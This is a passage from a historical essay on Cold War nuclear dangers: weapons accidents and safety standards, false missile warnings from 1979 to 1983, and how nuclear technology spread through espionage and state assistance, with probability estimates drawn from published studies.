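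Seventeen of the 32 accidents happened between 1956 and 1961, and only one happened after 1968. This suggests that the risk came more from flying the weapons than from having them, because the United States still had more than 20,000 warheads throughout the 1970s and 1980s. Bombers carried weapons on training flights as well as on alert, and three of the accidents involved transport aircraft used to move weapons or their parts.

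The journalist Eric Schlosser, whose book *Command and Control* (2013) revived interest in these accidents, considers the number 32 arbitrary. In *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Drollette, 2023), he said that half of the listed accidents could not have caused a nuclear explosion. Yet the list omits a fire in January 1961 at Lakenheath, an air base in England, that engulfed a hydrogen bomb under a fighter on alert. Schlosser obtained a declassified document listing about 1,000 accidents and incidents from July 1957 to March 1967, many of them trivial. His book also describes a Sandia study that found at least 1,200 weapons were involved in significant accidents or incidents between 1950 and March 1968. These counts cover different things and different periods, so they do not contradict each other.

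Much less is known about Soviet accidents. Two submarines sank with nuclear missiles aboard, K-129 in the Pacific in 1968 and K-219 in the Atlantic in 1986 after an explosion in a missile tube. Schlosser guesses that there were many more accidents, given the high rate of Soviet industrial accidents and the 1957 explosion at the Kyshtym nuclear plant. The evidence that the arms race caused accidents is therefore almost entirely American.

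### The one-in-a-million standard

By the late 1960s, Weaver writes, officials often quoted odds without saying whether they applied to one weapon or all of them, or to one year or a lifetime. In March 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, set two limits on the probability that faulty components would cause a nuclear explosion. Under normal conditions, the limit was one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a crash or a fire, it was one in a million "per warhead exposure or accident", in the original wording quoted by Wolfgang.

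The National Security Archive describes the standard differently, as a yearly risk of one in a million for an arsenal of at least 10,000 weapons. Walske's letter does not support this reading. An arsenal-wide limit would keep the yearly risk at one in a million however many accidents there were, whereas under Walske's wording each weapon involved in an accident adds its own risk. If 1,200 weapons were in accidents and each just met his limit, the chance of at least one nuclear explosion would be about 0.12 percent, or one in 830. A limit of one in a million per weapon per year would be far looser, allowing a yearly risk of about 3 percent for an arsenal of 30,000.

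Walske's standard applies to the design of a weapon and does not limit how often the armed forces expose it to danger. If SAC had doubled its armed flights, it would probably have had about twice as many crashes and twice the risk, even if every weapon met the standard. The standard also covers only component faults that occur before the weapon receives its arming signal, so it does not account for a crew member sending that signal by mistake.

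Testing could not show whether a weapon met the limit, because an engineer would need about three million tests without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below one in a million. William Stevens, who ran Sandia's nuclear safety department, distrusted the calculations that contractors offered instead. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001), he recalls analyses that put the odds of failure as low as one in 100 billion without any data to support them. He told his staff to look for a design whose safety did not depend on arguments about probability.

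### Safer designs and coded locks

Stevens's engineers heated and damaged weapon components to see how they would behave in an accident. The plastic around circuit boards charred and began to conduct electricity, so a fire could connect wires that the designers had kept apart. By mid-1969 the engineers had a simpler approach, which was to put the parts that fire the weapon behind a barrier that blocks stray electricity. The arming signal has to pass through "strong links", tough switches that respond only to a signal unlike anything a short circuit would produce. The barrier also encloses "weak links", parts that the weapon needs to explode and that fail early in a fire or crash. An accident should therefore disable the weapon before breaking through the barrier.

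Wolfgang explains that designers can also achieve a failure rate of one in a million by combining two safety systems that each fail once in a thousand times. Engineers can test for a rate of one in a thousand much more easily than one in a million. But multiplying the two rates is valid only if the systems fail independently, and the devices that responded to the fall at Goldsboro did not.

The armed forces were slow to adopt safer designs, partly because any added switch might fail in wartime. The Army had raised this objection in the late 1950s, when Sandia wanted missile warheads to have switches that would close only under the conditions of a real flight. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, wrote that seven types of air-delivered weapons had safety problems and needed to be modified or retired. According to the National Security Archive (2022), the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy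 Commission mostly delayed.

Sandia's later studies identified four types of weapons that needed urgent attention. The Pentagon accepted the recommendations in principle in 1979, but the same four were still a concern when Sandia reviewed its safety program in 1987. In another case, the Pentagon kept short-range missiles with a questionable warhead on alert bombers until 1990, when Defense Secretary Richard Cheney banned the practice in peacetime. By then, engineers had been working on safer designs for more than twenty years, and a senator and *The Washington Post* had taken up the issue.

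Permissive action links, or PALs, address unauthorized use rather than accidents. A PAL is a coded lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming the weapon. Sandia developed PALs for weapons overseas when allied forces were about to train with American weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation presents President Kennedy's decision to install them as a response to Goldsboro, but Stevens dates their beginnings to 1960, before the crash. Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in NATO countries in June 1962. Missiles on American submarines had no PALs throughout the Cold War. The Navy had long required weapons on its ships to have a removable part, which the local commander kept until it was time to fire. Stevens writes that this was intolerable for submarine missiles because it would have made them slower to use.

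### Whether such accidents are inevitable

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents whatever their operators do. These systems are so complex that small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and so tightly coupled that the failures spread before anyone understands them. Adding safety devices may make matters worse, because each one adds complexity. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to a Michigan reactor for safety broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, melting part of the core.

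High reliability theorists were more optimistic. They studied organizations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and concluded that people can run hazardous systems with very few accidents. They argued that this requires leaders who put safety first, staff who learn from mistakes, and backups for parts and people that might fail.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). American nuclear forces looked like a success for high reliability theory, because they had never had an accidental nuclear explosion or started an accidental war. But Sagan found a long series of close calls in their records, and some of the safety measures had created new dangers. The bomber over Thule, for example, was a backup for the radar station's communications, but a crash into the station could have cut them off and made an accident look like an attack.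 Sagan concluded that the evidence favored Perrow, although his cases were near misses, not the catastrophes the theory predicts.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) criticize both theories in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They argue that the high reliability theorists studied fairly simple systems with plenty of slack. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to have time to correct a mistake, and a carrier in peacetime can postpone its flights in bad weather. In war, speed and the mission compete with safety. This makes high reliability theory hard to apply to SAC, which tried to maintain wartime speed every day of the year.

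Dulac and colleagues also find Perrow too pessimistic, since the only engineering remedy he considers is adding backups. Designers can often remove a hazard or separate the parts of a system instead. The nuclear record supports them. As long as the removable capsule stayed out of the bomb, a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion, and this protection required no complicated electronics. A later example is the insensitive explosive described by Reese in *DoD nuclear mishaps*. It does not go off in a fire or on impact, so an accident is much less likely to scatter plutonium. The United States knew how to build weapons that could not explode by accident, but it wanted ones it could use within minutes.

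### The absence of an accidental nuclear explosion

None of these accidents caused a nuclear explosion, and the safeguards largely worked. The arm/safe switch held at Goldsboro, and at Palomares the conventional explosives in two sealed-pit bombs detonated without any nuclear yield. If accidental nuclear explosions had been likely, there would probably have been one.

The record cannot rule out smaller risks, however. In *A Perfect Record*, Rowan points out that it is hard to assess the risk of something that has never happened when there are few data and nobody can list every way it might occur. If 16 of the 32 listed accidents could have caused a nuclear explosion, the fact that none did is statistically compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a probability as high as 17 percent per accident. Even 1,200 exposed weapons without an explosion are compatible with a risk of one in 400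 each, which is 2,500 times Walske's limit. Engineers could not estimate the risk much better by analysis. When Sandia reviewed the stockpile in the mid-1970s, it could not establish how unsafe any given weapon was.

The size of the risk of a weapons accident is harder to establish than how the rivalry added to it. A country without a nuclear rival would have had little reason to keep armed bombers in the air day and night, as the United States was doing when it lost bombers at Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule.

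## False warnings and war scares

Long-range missiles allowed SAC to stop flying armed bombers around the clock, but SAC could not recall a missile, as it could a bomber, if a warning proved false. A Soviet missile would need only about 30 minutes to reach the United States, so anyone who wanted to fire back before it landed had to trust radars, satellites and computers. A fault in one of them could lead to a mistaken launch.

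### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the first enemy warhead lands. It appealed most to people who worried that an enemy who knew where missile silos were could destroy them. By 1970 some American officials feared that the Soviet Union would put several accurate warheads on its large SS-9 missile and aim them at the Minuteman silos. Launching on warning would make that accuracy useless, because the Minutemen would leave their silos before the warheads arrived.

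In the early 1960s, radar stations such as the one at Thule gave about 15 minutes' warning. Satellites that detect the heat of a rocket engine entered service in the early 1970s and raised this to 25 to 30 minutes. In that time officers had to check the warning, reach the president, explain the options and send out the order. A 1975 RAND study, published by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that Minuteman missiles would then take about seven minutes to reach high altitude. Missiles from submarines near the coast left even less time. In one case that the Pentagon examined in 1981, American command posts would come under attack 3.5 minutes after the first missile broke the surface, and no combination of systems and procedures was fast enough.

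Many U.S. officials disliked the idea of launching on warning. Around 1960, analysts for the National Security Council doubted that the country should fire missiles it could not recall solely because a warning system reported an attack. A witness remembered Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, insisting that the United States would never launch on warning while he was in office, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure enough survived an attack. In 1969 a White House analyst noted that half the initial reports from one type of radar were false.

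Supporters argued that launch on warning would strengthen deterrence. Harold Brown, a physicist who later became defense secretary, thought the ability to launch on warning would make an attack on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive". Soviet uncertainty about whether the United States would launch was enough to provide this benefit, so it would never have to do so. But to create that uncertainty, it had to keep missiles and crews ready to fire within minutes, and a false warning could then reach a president who had very little time to question it.

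An option to launch Minuteman missiles in this way entered the American war plan on October 1, 1979. William Odom, the military assistant to President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanted it removed because he thought the warning systems were too unreliable. He also pointed out that many of the missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. The year before, a Pentagon study had concluded that a president could decide within minutes to retaliate but should not have to. American missile submarines could also retaliate after an attack, so mutual deterrence did not depend on the option. The Soviet build-up threatened the American silos, but American planners chose launching quickly as one of the remedies.

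Soviet policy is less certain. American intelligence reported in the late 1970s that up to 70 percent of Soviet ICBMs could launch in about three minutes. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a leading critic of launch on warning, argued that it became central to Soviet strategy, while Pavel Podvig argues that the Soviet Union never adopted it. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes Perimeter, a system Soviet engineers built in the 1980s. If nuclear weapons had exploded and the leadership was out of contact, a few officers in a bunker could use it to send launch orders. Perimeter gave those officers great power, but it may also have made launching before an attack less urgent by guaranteeing retaliation afterward.

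### Test data in the live system

On November 9, 1979, warning displays falsely showed a mass Soviet missile attack on North America. The data came from the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado that assessed such warnings. A simulated attack from a computer test had somehow entered the live system. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president.

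Brown, by then defense secretary, sent Carter an explanation, which Odom forwarded under the title *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom 1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the radars that should have detected them picked up nothing. SAC and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly rather than through NORAD's computer, and within a minute their officers noticed that this data did not match NORAD's. Senior officers conferred by telephone and, according to Brown, dismissed the threat less than six minutes after the first alarm.

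Brown wrote that no American nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. Other accounts are more alarming. The National Security Archive reports that screens showed 1,400 missiles and that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown wrote his account the same month and gave detailed reasons, but he was defending a system he was responsible for, and he included points for reassuring Congress and allies.

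NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests, but for lack of funds it did not get one until after the alarms. Technicians were therefore testing software on the computer used to detect an attack, a danger that came from ordinary budgeting rather than from strategy.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, protested privately to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the protest as the start of a propaganda campaign and urged a sharp reply. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the Soviet concern was understandable and worried about American complacency. The reply nevertheless called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Hostility between the governments thus made it harder to discuss a danger they shared.

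### The failed chip

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on June 3, 1980, a display at SAC headquarters in Nebraska showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States. The number then jumped to 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its alert crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter, the SAC display showed 2,020 ICBMs six minutes after the first false signal. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and then 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed.

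Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the false alerts for the Senate Armed Services Committee. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater 1980) reports that officers recognized the data as false within minutes. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and the data showed different attacks at different command posts.

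The alarm still lasted about half an hour. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders, partly to make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also sets off precautions, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD had already confirmed that there was no attack. At Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, the president's airborne command post taxied into position but did not take off, according to a White House fact sheet released by the National Security Archive.

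Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in a device that prepared NORAD's messages for the other command posts. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD later switched to a test message with no missile count, which would have made the same fault much less dangerous. The explanation is not quite complete, because a six-second fault on May 28 had produced a display of 9,000 missiles, and NORAD could not make the chip fail again in later tests.

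The false warnings returned on June 6, while NORAD was running the system in its earlier configuration to find the fault. SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs, despite a software change intended to catch the error. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), some SAC crews started their engines again, but there was no threat assessment conference. SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the first false display.

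Hart and Goldwater denied that these alarms had brought the United States close to nuclear war. The bombers had started their engines, but a strike would have required many further decisions. Scott Sagan was less reassured. He argued that officers might have gone further if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same time or if relations had been worse. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a real warning.

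### How often alarms occurred

False warnings began long before NORAD had a computer network. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which the system reported as a missile attack. Hart and Goldwater explain that a system sensitive enough to catch every launch will also pick up other things. In 1979 officers held 1,544 routine conferences about events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, and another 78 about possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 and 69. Over those eighteen months, conferences about possible threats averaged about two a week.

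Only four of the events in those 18 months led to a threat assessment conference.

| Date | What the system reported | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| October 3, 1979 | a submarine missile off the West Coast | a rocket body about to fall from orbit |
| November 9, 1979 | a mass attack | test data |
| March 15, 1980 | four launches near the Kuril Islands, one apparently threatening | Soviet missile training |
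| June 3, 1980 | up to 2,020 missiles | a faulty chip |

The next level, a missile attack conference, would have included the president. None had ever taken place.

Odom was on the conference call of October 3 and described it the same day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom 1979). He wrote that he heard NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes". A second radar failed to confirm the missile, and the predicted time of impact passed. Odom told Brzezinski that he could have connected him and the president to the call at once, but that they would have had only uncertain data.

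### Brzezinski's night call

The best-known story about these alarms comes from Robert Gates, a White House aide who later became defense secretary. In his memoir *From the Shadows* (1996), Odom wakes Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then calls back to say there are 2,200. Brzezinski is a minute from phoning Carter when Odom calls a third time to report that other warning systems show no attack. Gates blamed a military exercise tape, so the National Security Archive's 2012 account dated the call to November 9, 1979.

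The hour and the numbers fit June 3, 1980 better than the November alarm. The June alarm began shortly before 2:30 a.m., and the displays went from 200 missiles to 2,020. Odom later wrote that he had monitored the conference call that night. In November, newspapers reported that nobody had informed senior officials, and Brezhnev complained about that. Kimball revised his essay in 2020 to reflect newly released documents and moved the call to June 3, but he still gave the November test data as its cause. Brzezinski probably received the call in June, and he or Gates later explained it wrongly. The only evidence of how close he came to telephoning Carter is from memory.

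### The Soviet alarm and Able Archer in 1983

On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, probably because of sunlight reflected from clouds. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false, reasoning that nobody would start a war with only five missiles. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* credits him with single-handedly stopping a Soviet retaliatory launch. That overstates his role, because he could not order a launch. His superiors could have waited for ground radars to confirm the attack, and if Podvig is right about Soviet policy, even a confirmed warning would not have led directly to a launch. Petrov's judgment still mattered because it kept a false alarm from reaching leaders who already feared an attack.

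They had some reason for that fear. President Ronald Reagan had called their country an evil empire and announced his missile defense program, and NATO was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. According to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*, Soviet radars and satellites could give 15 to 30 minutes' warning of an American attack, but a Pershing II could hit targets in the western Soviet Union in as little as eight minutes.

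In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which its staffs practiced releasing nuclear weapons. That year's exercise was unusually realistic, with dummy warheads on aircraft. Parts of the Soviet armed forces moved to an unusual level of alert, but the American officers in charge did not raise their own alert in response. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews American intelligence, concluded that the United States might have placed relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The board attributed the officers' decision to instinct, because they had no guidance based on knowledge of Soviet fears.

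The board had no access to original Soviet documents and had not interviewed Soviet officials. The historian Simon Miles, who used archives from the former Warsaw Pact for *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues that Soviet commanders recognized that they were watching an exercise and were not close to attacking. The historian Mark Kramer also doubts that there was a crisis. Some Soviet aircraft seem to have prepared for nuclear use, but that does not prove an attack was close, since SAC's crews had started their engines in 1980 without intending to attack. Soviet leaders could have feared an American first strike in general without believing that this exercise was the start of one.

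### The submarine B-59

The most disputed near miss occurred on October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. American warships cornered the Soviet submarine B-59, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo, and dropped small explosive charges to signal it to surface. The United States had sent Moscow an explanation of these signals, but the submarine's officers apparently never received it. The submarine was hot, its batteries were low, and it had lost contact with Moscow.

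Vadim Orlov, a communications intelligence officer aboard the submarine B-59, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo readied. In Orlov's account, Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, helped calm Savitsky. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, doubted that Savitsky had given the order. Arkhipov said the main danger came after B-59 surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired near it. Participants also disagreed about whose consent a launch required.

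Even in the milder versions, there were fewer protections than during the alarms of 1979 and 1980. In those alarms, NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon could compare their data, while the officers on B-59 had to judge from inside the submarine whether a war had started. The confrontation also gave them much less reason to assume the explosions were harmless.

### Small risks repeated over many years

A small yearly risk of war can become large over a long rivalry. Suppose the chance of nuclear war was 1 percent each year. The chance of avoiding war for 45 years is then 0.99 multiplied by itself 45 times, or about 64 percent. The chance of at least one war is:

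1 − 0.99^45 ≈ 0.36, or 36 percent

A yearly risk of 0.1 percent gives a total risk of only about 4 percent over the 45 years, and a yearly risk of 5 percent gives about 90 percent. The formula unrealistically assumes the same risk every year. If the risk had been 10 percent in 1962 and 0.1 percent in each of the other 44 years, the total would be about 14 percent, most of it from the Cuban crisis.

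Near misses do not show which yearly figure is right. Estimating the risk from them requires both the number of alarms and the chance that each would have led to war. Four threat assessment conferences in 18 months would amount to 120 over 45 years, if that rate had held throughout. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of leading to war, the total risk from them would be about 11 percent, and if the chance were one in 100,000, it would be about 0.12 percent. No false alarm has caused a nuclear war, but, as with the weapons accidents, that record does not rule out either figure, or even a yearly risk of 6 percent over the 45 years.

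Each newly discovered alarm shows that people were exposed to danger more often than historians knew, but also that they survived it one more time. Counting more alarms is therefore less helpful for estimating the risk of nuclear war than it might seem.

### Luck or safeguards

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017) that officials and scholars are too confident that people can control nuclear crises. Some good outcomes depended on circumstances that nobody controlled, or on people who did not follow orders. He argues that crediting these outcomes to sound management makes future crises look safer than they are.

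Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, took the opposite view in *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017). He reviewed 37 crises and incidents and concluded that human caution and effective safeguards were enough to explain why none had ended in nuclear war. The number of cases gives his argument some force, since 37 escapes would be very unlikely if each episode had carried a 50 percent chance of war. But it does not rule out smaller risks, because even with a 1 percent chance of war in each episode, there would have been a 69 percent chance of getting through all of them.

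The alarm of June 1980 is good evidence for Tertrais's argument. The sensors contradicted the displays and several command posts could see this, so the outcome did not depend on one unusually wise officer. If Orlov remembered correctly, B-59 fits Pelopidas's argument better, because Arkhipov could easily have been on another boat. Good procedures probably made most computer alarms fairly safe, but an isolated crew in a crisis depended much more on luck.

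### The hotline and more time to decide

During the Cuban crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct link between Washington and Moscow. It carried written messages, which gave leaders time to think and reduced the risk of misunderstanding. A 1971 agreement added satellite links. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes another update, signed in 1976 and apparently secret until 2013.

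The hotline made it easier to explain an accident or ask about a worrying troop movement. It was less useful against a false warning that lasted six minutes, and a leader who suspected a surprise attack might not have believed a denial.

After the June 1980 alarms, Odom called in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* for command posts and communications that could survive a large attack, so that a president would not have to respond within "the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". This would have reduced the danger of a false alarm without requiring the two governments to trust each other. But the United States kept its missiles ready for launch on warning even after the Soviet Union collapsed. George W. Bush and Barack Obama criticized the practice but did not end it.

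## How the rivalry spread nuclear technology and expertise

By 1990 seven countries besides the two rivals had built or tested a bomb, most recently Pakistan, and most had foreign help. The Cold War's role in that help varied widely. The Soviet Union aided China in 1958 as part of its Cold War strategy, while France aided Israel a year later mainly because of Egypt.

### Spies at Los Alamos

The Soviet Union was the first country to benefit from another's bomb program. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to Los Alamos in 1944 with the British delegation and gave Soviet agents detailed information about the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, at 19 the youngest scientist on the project, passed on secrets even earlier, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Fuchs confessed in January 1950 and spent nine years in prison, but American authorities never prosecuted Hall.

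Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project are fairly close. Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up Soviet work by one to two years, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years, and the Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years for all the spies together. Nobody can check these figures, because they depend on how fast Soviet scientists would have worked alone. In the 1990s, former Soviet intelligence officers claimed credit for the bomb, and the scientists responded by publishing the secret record. They admitted that the intelligence had helped them avoid unproductive approaches, but said they still had many problems to solve.

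*Catching Fuchs* considers a saving of this size insignificant compared with decades of confrontation. That may be too dismissive, since a delay of a year or more would have left the Soviet Union without a tested bomb when the Korean War began in June 1950. The spying also fed the arms race. Four days after Fuchs signed his confession, President Harry Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. The confession may not have affected that order, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) reports that the case definitely influenced a second order in March, which made the work more urgent.

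The rivalry only partly explains the spying. Fuchs was a communist who began passing secrets in 1941, when Britain and the Soviet Union were allies against Germany. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that some spies wanted to create a balance of terror before the West could exploit a nuclear monopoly. If so, they were acting on a rivalry they expected.

### Help from other governments

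Later bomb programs could also get help from friendly governments. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig compiled the most thorough list of sensitive nuclear assistance between 1945 and 2000 in *Importing the Bomb* (2009). He counted help with designing or building a bomb, transfers of significant quantities of weapons-grade material, and help with plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. He left out reactors, scientific exchanges and missiles, and required at least two sources for every case. The table groups his 12 recipients by supplier and gives the year help began.

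| Supplier | Recipients |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union | China (1958) |
| France | Israel (1959), Japan (1971), Pakistan (1974), Taiwan (1975), Egypt (1980) |
| Italy | Iraq (1976) |
| West Germany | Brazil (1979) |
| China | Pakistan (1981), Iran (1984), Algeria (1986) |
| Pakistan | Iran (1987), Libya (1997), North Korea (1997) |

Soviet help to China is the clearest example of the Cold War spreading the bomb. From 1958 to 1960, the Soviet Union supplied China with key parts for a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou and plutonium plants at Jiuquan, and trained Chinese technicians. After the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis, Soviet leaders feared an American attack on China and wanted China to be able to deter one. They ended the help once Khrushchev decided that a nuclear-armed China would damage Soviet interests in Asia. China tested a bomb in 1964 anyway, and by the late 1960s the Soviet government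 was considering an attack on the Chinese arsenal. Soviet leaders had also promised China a prototype weapon but withheld it, and Kroenig's list includes no transfer of a weapon design to China. George Michael's review of Kroenig's later book incorrectly states that the Soviet Union supplied the prototype.

France helped Israel's nuclear program mainly out of concern about Egypt. Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, supported the rebellion that French forces were fighting in Algeria, and Egypt also led the Arab states opposed to Israel. In 1958 Israel's nuclear program consisted of an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. French engineers then built a large reactor and a plutonium plant at Dimona. France also gave Israel a weapon design, trained Israeli scientists and let Israelis observe its nuclear tests. Israel assembled its first weapon by 1967. According to Wilson Center's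 *Book Discussion*, the United States had refused Israel this kind of help and tried to stop France from giving it. American intelligence warned in 1963 that a regional clash involving an Israeli bomb could draw in the superpowers. The Soviet Union also lobbied against the bomb, so France's help went ahead despite opposition from both superpowers.

China and Pakistan had a common enemy in India, and both opposed the Soviet Union. Kroenig dates China's main transfers to 1981 to 1986, while Michael puts them between the mid-1980s and the early 1990s. China supplied a weapon design, enrichment technology and, by Michael's account, 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. That would have been enough for two basic bombs, since international inspectors assume 25 kilograms is enough for one. Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant was fully working. In return, China received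 designs for advanced centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan had stolen the designs in Europe.

### Why the superpowers seldom helped

In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) assembled a second dataset, covering 1951 to 2000, to explain which states give such help. He compared states able to supply the technology with all states without nuclear weapons, according to IGERT's *Understanding Why Nuclear States Provide Sensitive Nuclear Assistance*, a summary from the American training program that supported him. He found that a state was more likely to help if it was weak relative to the recipient, if the two had a common enemy, and if it did not depend on a superpower for protection. Trade and economic need mattered little.

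Kroenig calls a state powerful if it could invade the recipient. He explained in a 2010 talk that such a state loses a great deal when the recipient gets a bomb, because it can no longer intervene safely or make credible threats, and an ally with its own weapons needs less protection. A weak state could not have invaded anyway, and may even gain if the new bomb constrains a stronger enemy.

The United States doesn't appear among the suppliers, and the Soviet Union appears once, for help it soon regretted. This counts against the claim that superpower rivalry spread the bomb. The two countries with the most nuclear knowledge were generally unwilling to share the most dangerous parts of it, and they pressured others not to.

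However, the list understates the American role. Wellerstein pointed out in a 2012 review of Kroenig's book that the United States had essentially accepted that British work on the Manhattan Project would lead to a British bomb. Kroenig doesn't count this. He also leaves out the weapon designs the United States shared with Britain from 1958, because Britain already had the bomb by then.

Rivalry of some kind remains central to Kroenig's explanation, since states are more likely to provide nuclear help when they share an enemy with the recipient. But the enemy was often regional, and in some sales, such as West Germany's to Brazil in 1979, the two states had no obvious common enemy.

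Kroenig also estimated that, after adjusting for wealth, industry, alliances and other factors, sensitive assistance raised a country's risk of acquiring the bomb by 711 percent, to about eight times what it would otherwise have been. Among the 18 countries that already had weapons programs, the increase was 338 percent. When he compared recipients of assistance only with similar countries that had received none, the increase was roughly 1,200 percent.

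These large effects come from very few events. Nine countries acquired the bomb during the period, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. Kroenig's standard error implies that assistance could have multiplied the risk by anything from about 2 to about 28. The result holds if he removes any one of the three countries, but loses statistical significance if he removes any two. Bowen, Tariq and Weisfeiler (2010), in *Nuclear Assistance Does Not Cause Nuclear Proliferation*, found that the effect largely disappeared when they used a broader measure of national capability.

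The individual cases are better evidence than the statistics. Israel could hardly have gone from a research reactor to a bomb in nine years without France. China's program had a large state behind it and would probably have succeeded without Soviet parts, but later. But eight of the 12 recipients still had no bomb in 2006, when North Korea became the fourth to get one.

### Atoms for Peace

The superpowers shared civilian technology far more freely than weapons technology. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a program to give other countries access to nuclear energy and research, and the Soviet Union soon made offers of its own. *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), the Watson Institute's summary of research by Jeffrey Colgan and Nicholas Miller, describes how both rivals abandoned secrecy and began sharing nuclear technology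 with allied states. Soon afterwards the two superpowers worked together to create the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which applies safeguards by inspecting facilities and checking that nobody has diverted material to weapons.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful assistance were more likely to start a weapons program and to complete a bomb, especially if they also faced a military threat. This was true even of apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. In a companion article, Fuhrmann found that suppliers mostly gave civilian nuclear help to strengthen allies, to court the enemies of their enemies, and, among democracies, to support one another. The first two motives are what one would expect from governments competing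 for influence.

India's 1974 nuclear test is an example of how the technology could be misused. The plutonium came from a research reactor supplied by Canada, which ran on heavy water from the United States. Both countries had provided these for peaceful purposes.

Nicholas Miller doubts that nuclear energy programs generally lead to bombs. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) lists 28 countries that built or inherited power reactors and never pursued a weapon. A reactor gives a country trained people and a source of plutonium, but it also attracts scrutiny from foreign intelligence agencies and makes the country dependent on imported fuel, which suppliers can cut off. As early as 1957, a report for the National Security Council argued that American leadership in civilian nuclear technology would make other countries more willing to accept safeguards.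 The Soviet Union similarly used fuel supplies to control its allies' programs.

Miller calculated how often countries started a weapons program between 1954 and 2000.

| Status of the country | Chance of starting a weapons program in a given year |
|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 0.25 percent |
| Power reactor operating | 0.17 percent |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 0.20 percent |
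| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51 percent |

The last two rows seem to support Fuhrmann, but the higher figure is based on only four programs. If one of those countries had decided differently, the gap would have been much smaller. Only Argentina had a power reactor running before it began pursuing a weapon, and scholars debate whether it ever wanted one.

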